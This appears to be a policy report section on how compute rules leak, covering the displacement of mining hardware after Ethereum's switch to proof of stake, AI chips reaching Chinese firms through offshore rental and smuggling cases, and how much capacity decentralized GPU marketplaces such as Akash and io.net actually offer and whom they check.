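Owners can also avoid a rule without moving their equipment abroad, by finding another use for it. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, provided a test on 15 September 2022, when it replaced mining with proof of stake, which uses an estimated 99.95 percent less energy. Under proof of stake, the software picks who adds the next block at random, with better odds for people who have pledged more coins as collateral. No government ordered the change, but it ended Ethereum mining everywhere at once, so miners could not continue by moving abroad.

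George and colleagues compared the hashrates of other coins in the 30 days before and after the switch. Ethereum Classic, Ravencoin and Ergo, which people can mine with GPUs, had some of the largest hashrate gains in their histories. Bitcoin's hashrate, which comes from ASICs, did not change. This difference is good evidence that Ethereum's miners caused the increases.

The size of the response is less certain. In terahashes per second (TH/s, or trillion guesses per second), Ethereum Classic gained 140, Litecoin 35, Ergo 30, Dogecoin 25 and Ravencoin 15. These gains total 245 TH/s, about 30 percent of Ethereum's 830 TH/s before the switch. But miners normally use ASICs for Litecoin and Dogecoin, so former Ethereum GPUs are unlikely to explain those two gains. Without them, the total is 185 TH/s, or 22 percent.

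Even this figure is approximate, because the coins use different formulas and a GPU can make many more guesses per second for some coins than for others. George and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Ethereum Classic offers the fairest comparison because its formula is a close variant of Ethereum's old one. Its gain alone equals 17 percent of Ethereum's former hashrate.

The same researchers estimate that American electricity use fell by 16.6 GWh an hour at the switch, or by 6.8 when they used a full year of data on either side. Over a year, the larger drop would total about 145 TWh, well above Neumueller's estimate for all Bitcoin mining in 2022. Even the smaller one would total about 60 TWh. Demand for air conditioning also declines in mid-September, and the weather controls may not have removed all of that effect. The changes in hashrate are better evidence of what miners did.

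*Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found that after China's ban, Bitcoin's block production became less evenly spread among participants relative to Ethereum's and took over six months to recover. The paper attributes this to hardware, since the GPUs used to mine Ethereum were easier to resell or reuse than Bitcoin's specialized machines. It compares only these two coins, so other differences between them could have contributed.

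Mining income, as well as hardware, limited the reuse of GPUs in other coins. A small coin pays roughly the same total reward however many miners join, so each new miner reduces everyone else's income. The immediate jump in hashrate therefore does not show how long the GPUs kept mining. Any GPUs that owners sold for gaming, rendering or AI would have taken longer to move and would not appear in any coin's hashrate.

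## How AI computing has crossed borders under export controls

George and colleagues extend their findings on Bitcoin mining to AI. They write that data centers may be less mobile than mining farms, but that AI work is easier to relocate because cloud routing lets companies send computing jobs to facilities anywhere in the world. They studied only mining, so the evidence on AI has to come from court cases, company filings and journalism.

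### Moving a mine and moving a training run

Moving a large AI cluster means finding or constructing a building designed for one, while Bitcoin mining machines can run almost anywhere with a power line. Mining machines are air-cooled and draw a few kilowatts each, and owners stack hundreds of them in a shipping container. A recent AI system such as Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 packs 72 GPUs into one liquid-cooled rack that weighs more than a ton and draws over 100 kilowatts. It needs coolant pipes, a strong floor and fast cables to the racks around it.

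AI data centers also need more reliable power than cryptocurrency mines do. The Energy Mag points out that miners can switch off when a grid is short of electricity, whereas AI data centers are built to run continuously. The surplus power that kept hidden mines running in Sichuan and Xinjiang would suit few AI data centers.

However, the chips alone are easy to ship. A 72-GPU rack costs over $3 million, so freight adds almost nothing to its price. Smugglers have therefore moved servers, which buyers install in existing data centers in China.

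The leading makers of mining machines, Bitmain and Canaan, are Chinese, and China's ban on mining left them free to keep manufacturing and exporting. AI developers, by contrast, depend heavily on Nvidia, an American company that has to follow American export rules. A developer that gets one cluster beyond those rules will still want newer chips within a few years, and will probably have to go back to Nvidia for them.

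A miner also needs few staff and no customers, and can stay anonymous, whereas an AI company needs specialized engineers and paying users, who generally know whose model they are using. This gives governments another way to intervene, as the EU does by regulating the sale of models.

Data and finished models cross borders easily. Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion training tokens would take up roughly 60 terabytes as plain text, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in about 14 hours. The finished model, at two bytes per parameter, would take 11 minutes. Image or video datasets can be far larger. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS, told Asia Times that US controls are limited in scope because they restrict shipments of chips but not the movement of data or trained models.

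GPUs are also easier to reuse than mining ASICs. If a government bars a data center from serving one group of customers, the owner can rent the same GPUs to someone else, so complying costs the owner less than it cost Chinese owners of Bitcoin ASICs.

These differences limit what we can learn about export controls from China's mining ban. China cut off the power to mining sites and let the machines leave, while an export control leaves the sites in the target country alone and tries to stop machines from getting there. The leakage estimates for mining therefore don't apply to chip export controls.

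The conversion of cryptocurrency mines to AI suggests that new data center sites are hard to find. Many mining companies have been converting their sites since 2025, even though almost nothing inside a mine is suitable for AI. The mines offer land with a large power connection, which AI companies would have less reason to pay for if new sites were easy to find. Riot, one of the biggest American miners, has built its AI expansion in Texas around a deal with the chipmaker AMD. The Energy Mag cites industry trackers' estimate that local opposition had delayed or blocked $64 billion of American data center projects by early 2026.

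This suggests that relocating a large AI data center would take longer than relocating a Bitcoin mine, which took six to nine months when BitFuFu looked for sites in America. But the evidence is mostly American, and the low Bitcoin price gave miners a separate reason to switch. Southeast Asia built new capacity quickly, and much of it served Chinese companies.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, American export rules mainly governed where chips went and did much less to regulate who used them over a network. The 2023 update was meant to stop shipments of chips that others acquired abroad for Chinese firms. But a Chinese company could generally rent chips in another country, subject to restrictions on certain uses and checks against sanctions lists, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

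The Chinese developers Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia by November 2025, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). TechSpot names Singapore and Malaysia among the host countries. The companies moved only their workloads. They leased capacity in data centers that non-Chinese firms owned and ran, as DZRH's *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* explains. A data center operator quoted in OODA Loop's *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* called the arrangement "all legally compliant". These articles all draw on the same Financial Times investigation, which relied on two people with direct knowledge and gave no chip count.

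The same two people said that offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier rules. The timing suggests that the tighter control on shipments pushed work abroad. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then limited H20 imports itself. In January 2026, a US rule allowed case-by-case sales to China of the more powerful H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit up to a million chips. But the Chinese authorities asked big technology companies to consider domestic chips first, according to Asia Times. So China's own policy may cause some of the demand for Nvidia chips abroad.

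In one of the better-documented cases, ByteDance used more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, identified the arrangement from filings that the British cloud company Nscale made for an American stock market listing. The customer was ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, which provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly in the filings.

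Two thousand chips may sound few next to the 200,000 in Colossus, but they could train a model that the AI Act covers. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used in training. If a run achieves 40 percent of that:

2,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At this speed the chips would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 64 days. Nscale has since agreed to larger deals. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that Tencent, another Chinese technology company, will use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. On similar assumptions, those chips could reach the threshold in less than three weeks. Neither report establishes how the capacity is split between training and running finished models.

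The biggest known contracts involve Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023. Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 and reported in December 2026 that the contracts covered $13.3 billion of restricted Nvidia hardware (carried by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, 2026). In one, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex paid a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems. Another was a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and GB300.

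Both entries work out at about $3.45 million per system. That price would be consistent with a 72-GPU rack, in which case the second order alone would cover nearly 32,000 GPUs. These are orders, however, and may not all have been delivered. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed's imports up to November 2025 totaled at least $4.6 billion and included at least 136,000 GPUs.

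The Apex contracts were for computing power in overseas data centers, and there were other projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Reuters could not tell from the documents who the end users were, and found no sign in them that hardware had reached China. The United States nevertheless blacklisted Apex and Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, citing concern that they might divert equipment to unauthorized users. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of the rules, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

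*Beyond the Matrix*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a June 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation that found Chinese engineers had carried hard drives of training data into Malaysia and trained models on restricted chips there. CSIS calls this a circumvention of US controls, though the chips stayed in Malaysia.

A December 2026 New York Times analysis used investment filings, trade records and industry data to examine 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at least 29 of them came from companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers. American banks, hedge funds and public pension managers had invested nearly $7.5 billion in China-linked companies that build, supply or run data centers in the region. The number of data centers does not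 show how many chips Chinese firms used, because one tenant may rent a whole building or a few racks.

Because this renting was generally lawful, nobody had to report it to an export authority. It came to light through unnamed sources, leaked documents and disclosures by a company seeking to sell shares in New York. Cases with a privately held owner and a discreet customer are probably missing from the public record.

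Under a rule change on 19 November 2026, data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China need a license to use advanced American chips, and many shipments to or within Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need one too, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Customers and suppliers reacted quickly. A week before the rule, Chinese companies were already asking operators about reserving overseas capacity, according to three unnamed people cited in *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). After the rule took effect, rents for Nvidia's B300 chips fell and Asian data centers looked for American customers, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). *SE Asian Data Center Boom to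 Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (Yicai Global, 2026) reported that Nvidia also told partners in the region it was temporarily suspending shipments.

The fall in rents suggests that Chinese companies had been important customers and that at least some of them were leaving. It also illustrates how easily owners can offer GPUs to someone else. But these reactions came in the first two weeks, when operators may have been waiting to learn how strictly the government would apply the rule.

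### Prosecutions for chip smuggling

Sending restricted chips to China without a license was illegal throughout this period. In the smuggling cases, the hardware itself moved.

The largest case concerns servers from Supermicro, an American manufacturer. US authorities arrested its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw in March 2026, and prosecutors allege a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China in 2024 and 2025. *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the servers contained B200 and H200 chips. The Commerce Department had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the buyer long before the charges became public.

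In December 2026, prosecutors added a third defendant, Shuwei Shao, whom they accuse of ordering servers for Megaspeed and customers in China. Some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Liaw is awaiting trial, Shao and the other defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, are fugitives, and no court has yet tested the allegations. The $2.5 billion is an upper figure for what reached China, because the original indictment gave a specific value, $510 million, only for servers that arrived in April and May 2025.

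The charges do not accuse Nvidia of taking part, and the company had already put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that diversion was hard to control because it probably began with a "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Nvidia's dominance of chip design lets regulators deal with one company at the start of the supply chain, but it does not give Nvidia control over later sales.

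Other American cases are much smaller. In a Florida case described by Fortune (2026), prosecutors said that defendants shipped 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two further attempts, involving ten supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200s. Epoch AI also lists the prosecution of a company called Hao Global, in which a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. In March 2026, an FBI investigation led to three arrests over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. The suspects allegedly certified falsely that the servers were not going to China.

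Investigations have also spread to Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, and that Megaspeed has announced an audit of its restricted GPUs.

Journalists have also found smuggled hardware. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, contained a GB300 NVL72 rack, one of Nvidia's most powerful products (carried by The Business Times as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). Two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell equipment there, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026).

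*Gigabyte Traces Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in Shanghai* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the server's Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, then traced the serial numbers to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. The serial numbers were useful only after somebody had found the machine, about a year after it was sold.

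### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI estimates that the known cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Two cases, Supermicro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000), account for 89 percent of that total.

The Megaspeed figure is based on 50,000 GPUs that remained unaccounted for after Nvidia cataloged about 86,000 of the company's at least 136,000 GPUs at Megaspeed sites. The remaining chips might have been in China, in storage or at a site Nvidia had not visited, so Epoch AI assumes that between none and all of them went to China.

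The research group then estimates the true total in two ways. The first starts from the known cases, discounts them for doubtful allegations, and scales up for smuggling that nobody has discovered. Epoch AI runs a simulation that draws thousands of random values for each uncertain number, but simple arithmetic comes close to its result. Taking the middle of its assumptions gives about 106,000 H100-equivalents for Supermicro, 55,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for everyone else. With 80 percent of reporting accurate and a quarter of smuggling detected, the total is:

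(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 / 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's own median for this method is 530,000. Changing only the detection rate to 80 percent lowers the rough total to 190,000, while a rate of 10 percent raises it to 1.5 million. These two totals span nearly all of Epoch AI's published range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Nobody has measured that rate for chips. Epoch AI based its figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

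The second method starts from sellers inside China, where reselling restricted chips is legal and the market is therefore fairly visible. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors but spoke to only 25, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips but spoke to only 11. Epoch AI multiplies a range for the number of sellers by a very wide range for annual sales per seller, about 200 to 12,000 chips, and adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. This gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

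Combining the two methods gives an estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The table compares this with earlier estimates by the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, all in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
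| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Total through 2025 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The agreement between the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because both relied on CNAS. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its seller model from CNAS. CNAS (2025) described its median estimate of about 140,000 chips in 2024 as an extrapolation from known cases, not a count of confirmed smuggling.

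The December indictment could raise or lower Epoch AI's estimate. In April, the group treated Megaspeed and the buyer in the Supermicro case as separate companies with different suppliers. If some of Megaspeed's missing chips were in fact Supermicro servers, the estimate counts them twice. But the indictment makes it more likely that hardware bought for Megaspeed ended up in China, which Epoch AI had treated as very uncertain.

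C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched public procurement and customs records. It found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought within about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume. The Supermicro case supports this, since the shipments C4ADS found are worth only about half a percent of the value alleged in that case alone.

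Undetected cases probably also differ from detected ones. A scheme that runs through an American manufacturer leaves evidence that American investigators can reach, and a long-running one gives them more chances to find it. Once they catch a repeat offender, they can also discover earlier shipments. This makes smuggling easier to detect than to intercept, as Epoch AI notes, but by the time investigators detect it, the chips have gone. A rising number of cases could mean more smuggling or just more investigation, especially in late 2026, when the Megaspeed scandal drew attention from reporters and governments.

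Case reports also leave out purchases that the controls deterred, which nobody can list, and Epoch AI excludes attempts known to have failed. The cases can show that smuggling was substantial, but not what share of China's demand the controls blocked. Nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls, so there is no chip equivalent of the leakage estimate for mining.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, but only 3 percent of the world's. These figures imply that China had around 9 percent of the world's AI compute, which seems low for a country with several leading AI developers. Export controls may explain much of this low share, along with China's own limits on imports and the capacity its companies rented abroad, which Epoch AI does not count as Chinese smuggling.

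Resale prices are another sign that the controls had some effect. Epoch AI has both the manufacturer's price and the resale price for two sellers. One sold about $50 million of hardware for $103 million, a markup of 106 percent, and the other sold $180 million of hardware for $230 million, a markup of 28 percent. A buyer could have avoided the markup by renting in Malaysia, but not every buyer could rent. Most of the institutions that C4ADS identified have ties to the Chinese government and defense industry, and an overseas provider that screened its customers properly should have turned many of them away.

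## What decentralized GPU marketplaces can supply, and whom they check

If an overseas cloud company turns a buyer away, the buyer could still look for GPUs on a decentralized marketplace. How much this weakens export controls or training rules depends on how many suitable GPUs these marketplaces have and who decides whether to rent them out.

### How a job runs on Akash

Akash is a marketplace that keeps its contracts on its own blockchain, a shared record like Bitcoin's. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the customer first writes a file listing the software to run, the hardware it needs and the highest acceptable price. The customer also deposits at least five ACT, credits worth about a dollar each, in an escrow account that the protocol controls while the job runs.

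Posting the file opens an order for about five minutes. Providers then bid to host the job in a reverse auction, competing on price. According to Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?*, each bid requires a refundable deposit, partly for security. The customer can pick any bid and may choose a provider for its location or reputation rather than its price.

Accepting a bid creates a lease on the blockchain, which fixes the price and reserves the hardware. The customer sends the full instructions straight to the provider, whose machine downloads the software as a container (a package holding a program and everything it needs to run) and usually starts it within a minute. The protocol pays the provider from escrow with every new block, about every six seconds. At a bid of 0.0085 ACT per block, the customer pays:

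0.0085 × 600 blocks per hour = 5.1 ACT, or about $5.10 per hour

The minimum deposit would last just under an hour at that price. The containers stop if the escrow runs out, and the protocol returns any unspent deposit if the customer closes the lease early.

Anyone can look up a lease, its price and its hardware on the blockchain, but Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* explains that the full instructions for the job never appear there. An investigator could count the GPUs leased to one account without learning who owns the account or whether the GPUs are training a model. Customers can also divide a job into groups and lease hardware for each group from a different provider.

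### Who can refuse a customer

Akash is permissionless at the protocol level. Anyone with suitable hardware can become a provider, according to Own Your Mind, an anonymous site that rates crypto projects. A customer working from the command line needs a funded crypto wallet but doesn't have to give a name in any of the steps above.

But an American company, Overclock Labs, develops the Akash protocol, recruits providers with expensive chips and sells reserved capacity. Customers can pay by credit card through a website called Akash Console, "like any other cloud provider", in the words of Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing*. They can sign in with a GitHub or Google account, according to Javed's *2025 Year in Review*, and a free trial requires a card. Under Overclock Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026), people who rent out a home GPU through the company's Homenode service agree to a contract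 with Overclock Labs Inc.

A regulator could therefore order Overclock to turn certain customers away. Those who depend on paying by card would lose access, but those with their own wallets could carry on. Only the providers could then refuse them, by not bidding on their jobs or by closing their leases. In June 2026 only 61 providers were active, few enough for an authority to contact individually if it could identify them and had jurisdiction over them.

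Some people can also influence the protocol. Javed recounts that during a spam attack in March 2025, the core developers and the operators who maintain the blockchain changed its transaction costs within hours.

Other marketplaces leave more control with a company. Vast.ai matches customers with independent hosts but runs the website, accounts and payments itself. In the forum thread *Vast.ai*, a company representative describes it as a Delaware corporation that processes cards through Stripe. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Vast.ai*, a review for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that the company also takes cryptocurrency through Coinbase and Crypto.com and generally tells customers a host's location but not its name.

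io.net has its own token and combines GPUs from several networks. However, the software that matches customers with machines is closed source, and Own Your Mind calls it "a centralised GPU marketplace with a token". Render, whose parent company is the graphics firm OTOY, began by sending animation frames to separate GPUs and now also runs AI models.

Bittensor is a blockchain that hosts many specialized markets, called subnets, some of which rent out GPUs. Anyone can register a machine for a fee, but each subnet's owner writes the rules for scoring machines and paying their operators. Customers often rent through a separate company's website, which could turn them away even though anyone can supply a machine.

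### Counting the GPUs

Marketplaces' published totals often include every registered machine, whether or not a customer can rent it. Many networks also issue tokens to suppliers for each hour a device is online, according to Carpinito's io.net-funded report, *Decentralized Compute Networks* (2025). This gives suppliers a reason to report devices that don't exist. *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility* (2025) lists misrepresented capacity among the obstacles to decentralized compute markets.

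The best-documented case of faked GPU supply occurred at io.net in 2024, shortly before it planned to give away tokens. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports that chief executive Ahmad Shadid said about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect. Some suppliers had passed off virtual GPUs as real ones, and others had used leaked user IDs to display fake machines on the public dashboard. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that io.net cut its count from over 500,000 machines to 120,000 after a first round of tests, and then to about 12,000 that were real, active and able to work in a cluster.

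The gap between registered and active GPUs did not close after the attack. Own Your Mind reports that io.net has 327,000 registered GPUs, but that only about 6,720, or 2 percent, are verified as active each day. Own Your Mind is an anonymous site and therefore a weak source, but its percentage is close to what io.net itself found in 2024.

GPU.net advertises 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers. In *GPU.net*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that they tried to book H100s and H200s in the SXM version, which is built for large servers, and that every attempt failed. They did obtain one H100 of another type and a machine with two L40S chips. One machine was in Montreal and the other in Melbourne, both in the data centers of conventional cloud companies that regulators can approach directly. Several marketplaces also resell capacity from elsewhere, so adding up their totals would count some machines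 twice.

Akash publishes a live count of its GPUs, which is more useful than a total of past registrations. An Akash Network snapshot from November 2024 shows 645 GPUs, of which customers were using 427. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* reports an average of 334 GPUs for the first quarter of 2026, down from almost 800 in the previous quarter. Customers were using 84 of the 334, or 25 percent. (TokenPost gives 33.7 percent, apparently because it divided the number of GPUs in use by the number idle.) By 23 June, the network had 249 GPUs, with 119 in use, according to indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026).

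Most of these figures do not separate data center chips from gaming cards, but Akash's subsidy records do. By September 2025, the network had paid for contracts covering 456 H100s, 88 H200s, 160 A100s and 104 RTX 4090 gaming cards, according to Akash Network's *Provider Incentive Pilot 3*. As contracts expired, Overclock asked for money to keep only 24 H100s, 64 H200s and 32 A100s for another year. In the same request, Akash Network's *PIP3.5 — GPU Capacity Maintenance via Provider Incentive Program*, Overclock dropped a plan for 32 B200s because they were scarce and expensive.

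The request put the cost of those 120 chips at $1.67 million a year, or about $4,570 a day. In February 2026 they earned about half that. By May they earned $4,950 a day, an increase that Akash Network's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026) credits to Overclock's sales work. So even the best chips on a permissionless protocol depended on a company to recruit suppliers and find customers.

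Competition for chips probably helps explain why Akash's supply shrank. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. With demand that high, an H100 owner has little reason to wait for small jobs.

Marketing figures for Akash look much larger. Javed's review of 2025 lists "1,000+ GPUs deployed", but this appears to be a running total, since according to the subsidy request the program had brought in over 1,100 high-end GPUs to date. DEXTools' promotional guide *What Is Akash Network?* (2026) refers to "hundreds of independent providers", several times the number on the dashboard.

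| Marketplace | Advertised or registered | Measured or obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Akash | More than 1,000 GPUs deployed | 249 online, 119 in use (June 2026) |
| io.net | 327,000 GPUs registered | About 6,720 verified active per day |
| GPU.net | 121,000 GPUs | Three GPUs rented; H100 and H200 SXM bookings failed |
| Vast.ai | No total used here | 10 offers of H100s and 20 of A100s (31 May 2026) |

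*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) is the source of the Vast.ai figures. An offer can include several GPUs, so ten offers might mean 80 H100s if each were a full eight-chip server. Basu also found exactly 64 offers for each of three gaming cards, which looks like a limit on search results. He estimated that Vast.ai had about 2,000 low-cost machines.

Even chips that appear on a marketplace can be hard to get. In November 2025, Nanos, Nishball and Patel reported in *Akash Network* that they could not get any H100 or H200 on Akash, and that a request for an RTX 4090 received no bids in a few hours. Yet Akash's own records show that use of its subsidized H100s averaged only about 59 percent over the preceding year. Some of the idle chips may have been set aside for other customers.

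### How many GPUs could a token attract?

The cryptocurrency Pearl suggests that far more GPU owners would join a permissionless network if it paid enough. Pearl pays miners for multiplying large grids of numbers, the main operation in AI, and its promoters say this produces useful AI work. Basu found that the network accepts random numbers and that the most popular mining program appears to contain no code for running AI models.

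In May 2026, Pearl's miners had computing power equal to about 320,000 RTX 3090 gaming cards. An H100 earns about eight times as much from Pearl as an RTX 3090, so the miners' computing power equaled about 39,000 H100s for that task. This estimate is based on the network's total speed, not a count of machines. In a sample of 8,012 machines, Basu classified only 289 (3.6 percent) as fast enough to be an H100 or better.

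Mining also took GPUs away from other customers. After the mining program's release on 15 May, use of low-cost GPUs on Vast.ai rose from 57 to 94 percent, and their average price was 38 percent higher than before Pearl's launch. Data center GPU prices rose 15 percent over the same period, so Basu attributes the remaining 23 percentage points to Pearl. Basu describes one owner who switched five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to mining.

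Like Bitcoin miners, Pearl's miners do not need to cooperate, because each can work on its own grid of numbers. Whether many scattered machines could train one model together depends on the training methods covered in the next section.

### The chips needed for a large training run

A training run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP shows how small the rental supply is. At 40 percent of its peak speed, the efficiency assumed for ByteDance's chips in Norway, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second:

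10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 GPU-seconds, or about 6.9 million GPU-hours

6.9 million / (90 days × 24 hours) ≈ 3,200 H100s

At Akash's average H100 price in November 2026, $2.73 an hour, the run would cost about $19 million. That is nearly four times the $5 million that all Akash customers had spent since the network began, according to *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026). A well-funded AI company could pay that, but Akash has too few chips. The 120 data center chips in the early-2026 subsidy plan are equivalent to about 98 H100s and would take eight years to complete the run. Even if all 249 GPUs on the June dashboard had been H100s, the run would have taken more than three years.

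A cluster of 3,200 H100s is not unusual elsewhere. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 6,128 H200s in Japan's ABCI 3.0 and 4,480 H100s in Barcelona's MareNostrum 5, both used for research. The largest single data centers held roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly a hundred times the 3,200 in this example.

The chips would also have to exchange data quickly. Akash's standard rentals run in containers on individual providers' machines. Customers who want several machines with fast links must request a quote, as must those who want a cluster from Vast.ai. They then have to deal with a company that can ask who they are.

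Carpinito estimates that training across several machines can take two to three times as long over the slower network connections common on decentralized services. Despite io.net's funding, the report concludes that reserving space on an established supercluster is still the most reliable way to train a leading model.

Some networks claim or plan to have more hardware. According to a promotional article on Coinlive, the Gonka network has over 9,000 H100, H200 and similar GPUs. That would nominally be enough for the example, but the article describes the GPUs as running trained models to answer requests, which does not require all of them to work together.

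Akash has planned to acquire 7,200 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to DEXTools. These would equal about 16,000 H100s and could reach the European threshold in less than three weeks. But Own Your Mind reports that the plan involves commercial data centers and vetted operators. A government could therefore easily find the cluster and identify who runs it.

### What the marketplaces can run now

Many AI jobs need far fewer chips. Carpinito recommends decentralized services for rendering and for running models on large batches of data, where each machine can work separately. Javed reports that AkashML, the network's service for running models, processed 1.7 billion tokens a day in early 2026. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that workload would come to:

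2 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.7 × 10^9) = 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP per day

Seven H100s could do this at the speed assumed above, but running a model is usually less efficient than training one, so the service might need a few dozen.

A marketplace too small to train a leading model can still run one. In 2024, Akash Network offered Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained using nearly four times the European compute threshold. A customer could also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and one machine is enough to do this for many models.

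Small training runs from scratch are possible too. If a customer could rent Akash's 64 subsidized H200s together for 90 days, the chips would supply about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 4.7 trillion tokens. They could pass 10^23 FLOP, the rescinded American reporting threshold for biological models, in about 45 days. A rule aimed at small, specialized models would therefore need to cover marketplaces much sooner than one aimed at the largest general models.

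### Identity and sanctions checks

Marketplaces differ widely in what they ask of customers. MicroDC, a small one, requires both hosts and renters to upload a government ID and pass a liveness check, which tests for a real person. It also bars accounts from countries under US sanctions or European and UN embargoes. AITECH's *Prohibited Jurisdictions & Sanctions Compliance* describes a ban on access from sanctioned countries.

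RunPod, a commercial GPU rental service, relies on users to declare, under terms reproduced by ConductAtlas, that they are not on a sanctions or export-control list and are not owned by or acting for anyone who is. RunPod can close an account over a false declaration, but it must first discover that the declaration is false.

Credit cards provide some identification on Vast.ai and Akash Console because the card issuer normally knows its customer, but the person paying may not be the one using the GPUs. io.net obtained a SOC 2 security audit in April 2025, according to Carpinito, and Vast.ai claims one too. Such an audit examines how a company protects systems and data, so it does not replace customer checks.

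Sanctions checks also miss many customers that export controls now cover, since most companies headquartered in China are not on a sanctions list. To catch them, a marketplace would need to know who controls each customer, not just which country the customer connects from. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would require American cloud providers to identify customers and their main owners, but on a permissionless protocol it is unclear who counts as the provider.

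Operators argue that open access helps people the large clouds serve badly. Javed writes that business buyers waited six to twelve months for H100s in 2025, and that some companies did not want to send sensitive data through OpenAI or Google. Akash Network says that large clouds often give their biggest customers priority. Carpinito writes that startups had to "audition" for GPUs in 2024, and that some cloud providers demanded shares in the business.

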